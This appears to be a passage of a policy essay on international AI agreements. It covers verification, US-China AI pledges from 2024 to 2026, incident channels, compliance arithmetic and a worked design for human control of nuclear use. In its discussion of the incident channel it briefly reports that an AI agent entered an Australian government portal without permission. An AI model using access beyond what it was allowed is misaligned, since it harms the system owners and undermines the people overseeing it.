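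Even with monitoring, an AI pause would not last forever. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries could not make the deal at all. These figures rest on assumptions from a future scenario, so the exact durations mean little. The general direction is more reliable, because a country with more chips can usually do the same work faster.

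Suppose that, in the compliance inequality, deterrence requires an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, and that inspectors have the same chance of success each month. If they have 12 months to find the cheat, that monthly chance must be about 13 per cent. If they have 5.7 months, it must be about 24 per cent.

An agreement without inspectors would probably fall far short of that. The Soviet germ programme came under strong suspicion about five years after the Convention took effect. If a hidden AI project took five years to discover on average, the chance of finding it within 12 months would be about 18 per cent. In the earlier example, that is just above the 17 per cent needed to deter a state from building the weapon of little use, but far too low to deter it from building the valuable one. The chance could be higher for a project that needed a large data centre.

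Narrower promises could hold better where states have little wish to break them. Most governments already want people to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, since a computer's mistake could destroy their own country. Nobody can check a promise to keep it that way, but if other states keep the promise, a state may gain no more by breaking it than by keeping it, and then no check is needed. The exception would be a weak nuclear power that wanted automatic retaliation because it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack.

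Most states would also give up little by promising not to use AI to develop germ weapons. Lewis suggests that China, Russia and the United States could make this promise as a political commitment, although he doubts that their leaders are ready to do so. He argues that AI makes such weapons easier to design but no easier to control after release. The promise would thus have the same strength and weakness as the Convention.

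A promise not to steal other countries' models would also be narrow, but it would probably fail without checks, because the models are valuable and theft is hard to prove.

Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and pause particular kinds of work when those signs appear. She thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit, and it should be easier to sign because it restricts nothing at first. But the country where the signs appeared would probably be the one closest to a breakthrough, so it would have to report them and pause its work just when it had most to gain by keeping quiet.

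## What could an AI agreement take from the Convention?

The United States and China have already made each other a few narrow promises about AI. None includes verification, so they resemble the Convention on a much smaller scale.

### What the two governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the American account, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had long resisted saying so in public, and the United States had adopted a similar rule for itself a month before the meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The United States had also acted first on biological weapons in 1969, and both times it gave up something it did not want.

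Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues, and predicted that the talks would lean towards issues such as export controls.

The September summit in Washington produced two nearly identical texts, one American and one Chinese. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them side by side. In the American text, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same promises but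 uses the term AI. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would count. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, and neither text settles whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident.

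Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described an understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone choosing a target would be covered by the first version but probably not by the second.

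The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. On AI, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against its safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, does not mention military AI either. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

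| Pledge | What each side promised | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both: humans keep control over the decision to use them | A leak from inside a command system, or an accidental launch |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both: officials meet to discuss risks and benefits | A missed meeting |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both: set one up, with no published duty to use it | No channel, or a warning that nobody answers |
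| Military AI, November 2026 | American account: no major operation without a human involved. Chinese account: AI stays under human control | Almost nothing, since neither side has defined "major" or "involved" |

The dialogue does not restrain anybody, although anyone could notice a missed meeting. The promises about nuclear and military decisions might restrain armed forces, but outsiders would be unlikely to see a breach.

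### Building confidence without limiting AI

Erica Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, argued that the dialogue and the incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to war. In her view, the dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

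On this account, both governments want AI's military advantages, such as faster intelligence analysis and better targeting, but worry about how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Their worries only partly overlap, because Chinese leaders also think about threats to the Communist Party's rule.

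The Convention's yearly declarations are also called confidence-building measures, but they are supposed to settle doubts about whether a state is breaking a ban, which is harder because a guilty state has every reason to lie. A government whose AI system has just attacked a foreign network by accident usually wants its rival to know that it was an accident. It has much less reason to report an incident that the rival would never have noticed, especially if the report would reveal a secret project. The channel is therefore worth having for the accidents most likely to start a crisis, but neither government could use it to check whether the other was keeping to a limit.

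### Banning a purpose

Article I of the Convention bans germs based on their purpose and quantity. An AI agreement could use the same method against deliberate misuse, for example by forbidding states from using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a rule would still apply to models built with future methods, whereas a limit on training compute may be out of date within a year or two.

A ban based on purpose would do little to stop developers from losing control of AI. Germ weapons are dangerous mainly because of what their owners intend, but a developer could build superintelligence for peaceful reasons and still lose control of it. An agreement to prevent this has to limit the systems themselves, or the research behind them, whatever the developer's purpose.

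Even for misuse, a ban based on purpose would have the same loophole as the Convention's permission for "protective" work. A laboratory that tests whether a model can design a dangerous virus is doing much the same work as one that wants the virus, and its government will call the work defensive. The parties could narrow the loophole by requiring governments to register such tests in advance, stating their purpose and scale, and by treating unregistered tests as a breach. A government could still lie in the register. But if an unregistered test leaked, the other parties would only have to prove that it took place, which is much easier than proving what the people in charge intended.

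### Declarations that somebody checks

An AI version of the yearly declarations might list large data centres, the biggest training runs, serious incidents and the rules for human control of weapons. If only a few countries took part, they would probably read one another's declarations closely, unlike most of the Convention's parties, but a country could still leave out an important site.

The most useful change would be a small technical staff allowed to analyse the returns. The Convention's support unit has no such mandate, and Iran has tried to stop it from using open sources. An AI agreement should state from the start that analysts may compare returns with satellite images, chip sales and electricity records, and may ask about anything that does not match. This would not find a well-hidden site, but a government that filed a false return would have to keep it consistent with a lot of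 evidence it does not control.

The analysts would also need a way to hear from employees. A treaty could require each country to protect staff who report a breach. That might help an engineer at a private company in a country with independent courts, but it would hardly help one in a secret military project. The Soviet defectors Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek had to leave their country before they could speak freely, so a promise of asylum from other members might help more than a law in the country breaking the agreement. The analysts would have to check what they heard, because defectors sometimes invent things.

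Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept transparency about AI roughly in proportion to the danger they see. If so, governments may agree to fill in only a short form at first. The parties should be able to lengthen it quickly after a serious incident, when governments are most willing to share information.

### A duty to answer questions

Both of the Convention's meetings about a suspected breach ended without a finding, because they had no investigators and needed everyone's agreement.

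The START I treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, used a standing commission instead. According to Wasil and colleagues, diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. They worked in private and by consensus, yet they and other diplomats resolved the disputes that arose. Inspections and satellites helped by giving them facts to discuss.

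The later New START treaty had a similar commission, but Russia stopped attending after October 2021, halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A commission can sort out misunderstandings between governments that want to keep a treaty, but it can't force a government to attend.

The United States and China could expand their incident channel into something similar by promising to answer questions within a fixed number of days. Their experts could then meet and, if they disagreed, record both views rather than nothing. Refusing to answer would itself be a breach, and the other side would know about it without entering a laboratory. A government could still answer falsely, but it would have to commit to a particular story early.

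### Limits that fall by themselves

The Convention's review conferences, held every five years, are too infrequent even for biology. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, it falls nearly 8,000-fold in five years, so a compute limit set at one conference would be almost meaningless by the next.

A standing scientific body could advise the parties much more often, and Wasil and colleagues stress that any governing body for AI needs technical experts. But expert advice achieves little if one government can block action on it. Their case studies include the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Like the Convention, it decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the control lists.

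An agreement with many members could let a majority revise the technical limits. Majority voting wouldn't help if there were only two members, but they could agree that the limits would tighten by default. For example, the compute limit might fall by half every six months unless both governments voted to hold it steady. At the sixfold rate it would need to fall about 2.4-fold in that time, so even this schedule would be too slow. But a deadlock would at least tighten the limit instead of leaving an obsolete one in place. However, the limit would eventually restrict harmless work, and either government could then refuse to relax it unless the other made a concession.

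### Courts, investigators and the veto

Article IV of the Convention relies on national laws. Such laws could do more for AI than for germ weapons because private companies do most of the leading AI work. A law could require named executives to certify that their companies had stayed within the agreement's limits, and make false certification a crime.

National law still does little to stop a government from breaking its own promise. Dodge and Hochberg argue that it could also affect the two countries unequally, if American courts enforced it and Chinese authorities did not. Countries could partly address these problems by writing laws that explicitly cover state agencies and their contractors, so that officials could not treat a secret project as exempt. They could also exchange records of prosecutions along with the texts of their laws. If a country had never brought a case, its companies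 might all be complying, but other countries could reasonably ask how it knew they were.

A complaint to the Security Council would be useless against the United States or China, since both have a veto. The usual remedy is to separate fact-finding from punishment. Nuclear inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the Council. Wasil and colleagues describe how this worked with Iran. An opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Council later imposed sanctions. The inspectors could establish facts without the Council's permission, but the consequences still depended on what the major powers wanted.

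The way the same board allocates seats suggests how to reassure the leading countries. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22. An AI body could likewise guarantee seats to the United States and China without giving either a veto over investigations.

Governments might refuse to let an investigative body into their own laboratories. They could start with incidents abroad, where the victim can invite investigators in. If an AI agent breaks into an Australian system, it leaves traces in Australia, which investigators can examine without entering the country that built the agent. This would work for attacks and accidents that reach other countries, but not for a hidden training run.

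Other countries may want something in return for joining. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical organisations help their members with peaceful uses, and suggest sharing safe applications of AI in the same way. That could attract countries with little AI of their own. It is a poor fit for China and the United States. The US government tightened controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Help that persuades a country to join may also strengthen a rival, as with Articles III and X of the Convention.

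### Sign now, verify later?

Nearly all these repairs would be easier to include in the original agreement than to add later, but insisting on them could delay it for years.

The ban on making chemical weapons shows the harm in waiting for a treaty that can be verified. Governments held out for inspectors and got a much stronger treaty than the Convention, but it took effect 22 years after the Convention did. In the meantime, Iraq used gas and the United States resumed making chemical weapons. Twenty-two years would be far too long to wait for an AI agreement.

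Supporters of signing first can also point to nuclear verification, which became strong only after a weak start. But governments could strengthen it by giving more powers to an agency that already had inspectors and laboratories. The Convention's parties had to negotiate a new agency in the 1990s, and states that disliked the idea had a say in every line of the text. By then those states had the benefits of membership, so they risked little by refusing further obligations.

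A weak first text is therefore most likely to become permanent if it creates no organisation and lets any member block improvements. The American and Chinese pledges have both faults. Between 2024 and 2026 their subject grew from nuclear weapons to military AI, by Bessent's account, but the governments published no definitions or checks. Vague wording also made the wider diplomacy easier. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability" in May, and called this a "mutually useful ambiguity". An ambiguous phrase helps leaders to sign, but gives them little to appeal to when they later disagree about its meaning.

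Leaders may also treat a weak pledge as a solution. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, while Trump opposed global AI rules at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Signing before verification is agreed makes sense for promises that states would mostly keep anyway, because little is lost if verification never follows. Signing a general halt this way is much riskier, because it could leave the more cautious country exposed while talks on verification continued. Before signing that kind of limit, governments should at least be able to monitor the largest data centres.

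A deadline for agreeing on checks might help, but it is hard to decide what should happen if the parties miss it. If the whole agreement expires, a state that wants to escape it only has to stall, but if nothing happens, the parties have little reason to meet the deadline. As a compromise, promises that require states to give up little could be permanent, as the Convention's ban is, while more demanding ones would lapse unless the parties agree on how to check them.

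### A worked example: who decides on nuclear use

Suppose the United States and China wanted to turn the 2024 statement into a proper agreement. Neither government has proposed the design below, and the numbers in it are illustrative.

The agreement would ban AI systems from ordering or carrying out the use of nuclear weapons, and would define human control by three tests. A named official must give the order. If that official does nothing, the weapons must stay where they are. The official must also be able to see at least some warning data that has not passed through an AI system. AI could still help analyse radar signals or plan defences.

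| Part | Rule | What it would assure | What it would not assure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The three tests | Both governments mean the same thing by "human control" | That their equipment passes the tests |
| Yearly declaration | The defence minister and the senior nuclear commander certify that it does, and report changes within 30 days | Two named people have to ask the question and sign the answer | That the answer is true |
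| National law | Building or ordering a forbidden system is a crime, and staff may report one to an official outside the chain of command | Some protection against a rogue project or gradual drift | Protection against a government that orders the breach itself |
| Questions | Each side replies within two days, and the two sides test the channel every month | Somebody will answer in a crisis | An honest answer |
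| Expert panel | Equal numbers from both countries and three members from elsewhere, who can publish a finding by majority vote | An outside judgement on declarations, leaks and accidents | Access to command computers |
| Review | The parties update the tests every two years, and the ban continues if they can't agree | A failed meeting does not end the promise | That the tests keep up with the technology |

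The two armed forces could run the channel under the crisis memorandum they have already agreed to conclude. The rules don't require either side to reveal its software or the location of its command posts, which makes the design more acceptable but limits what it can detect.

If somebody revealed a system designed to retaliate automatically, the tests would catch it. They would not prevent an official with four minutes to decide from simply approving what a computer recommends. The agreement would also leave both countries free to build more capable AI and use it in conventional war.

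How much this matters depends on how tempting an automatic system is. In the compliance inequality, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 and getting caught is worth 5. If a government sees only a slight advantage in a secret automatic system and values it at 10.5, a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Leaks and defectors might provide that. If a government fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and values the system at 15, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. Nothing in this design comes close to that, so the agreement would not deter such a government if it were willing to lie.
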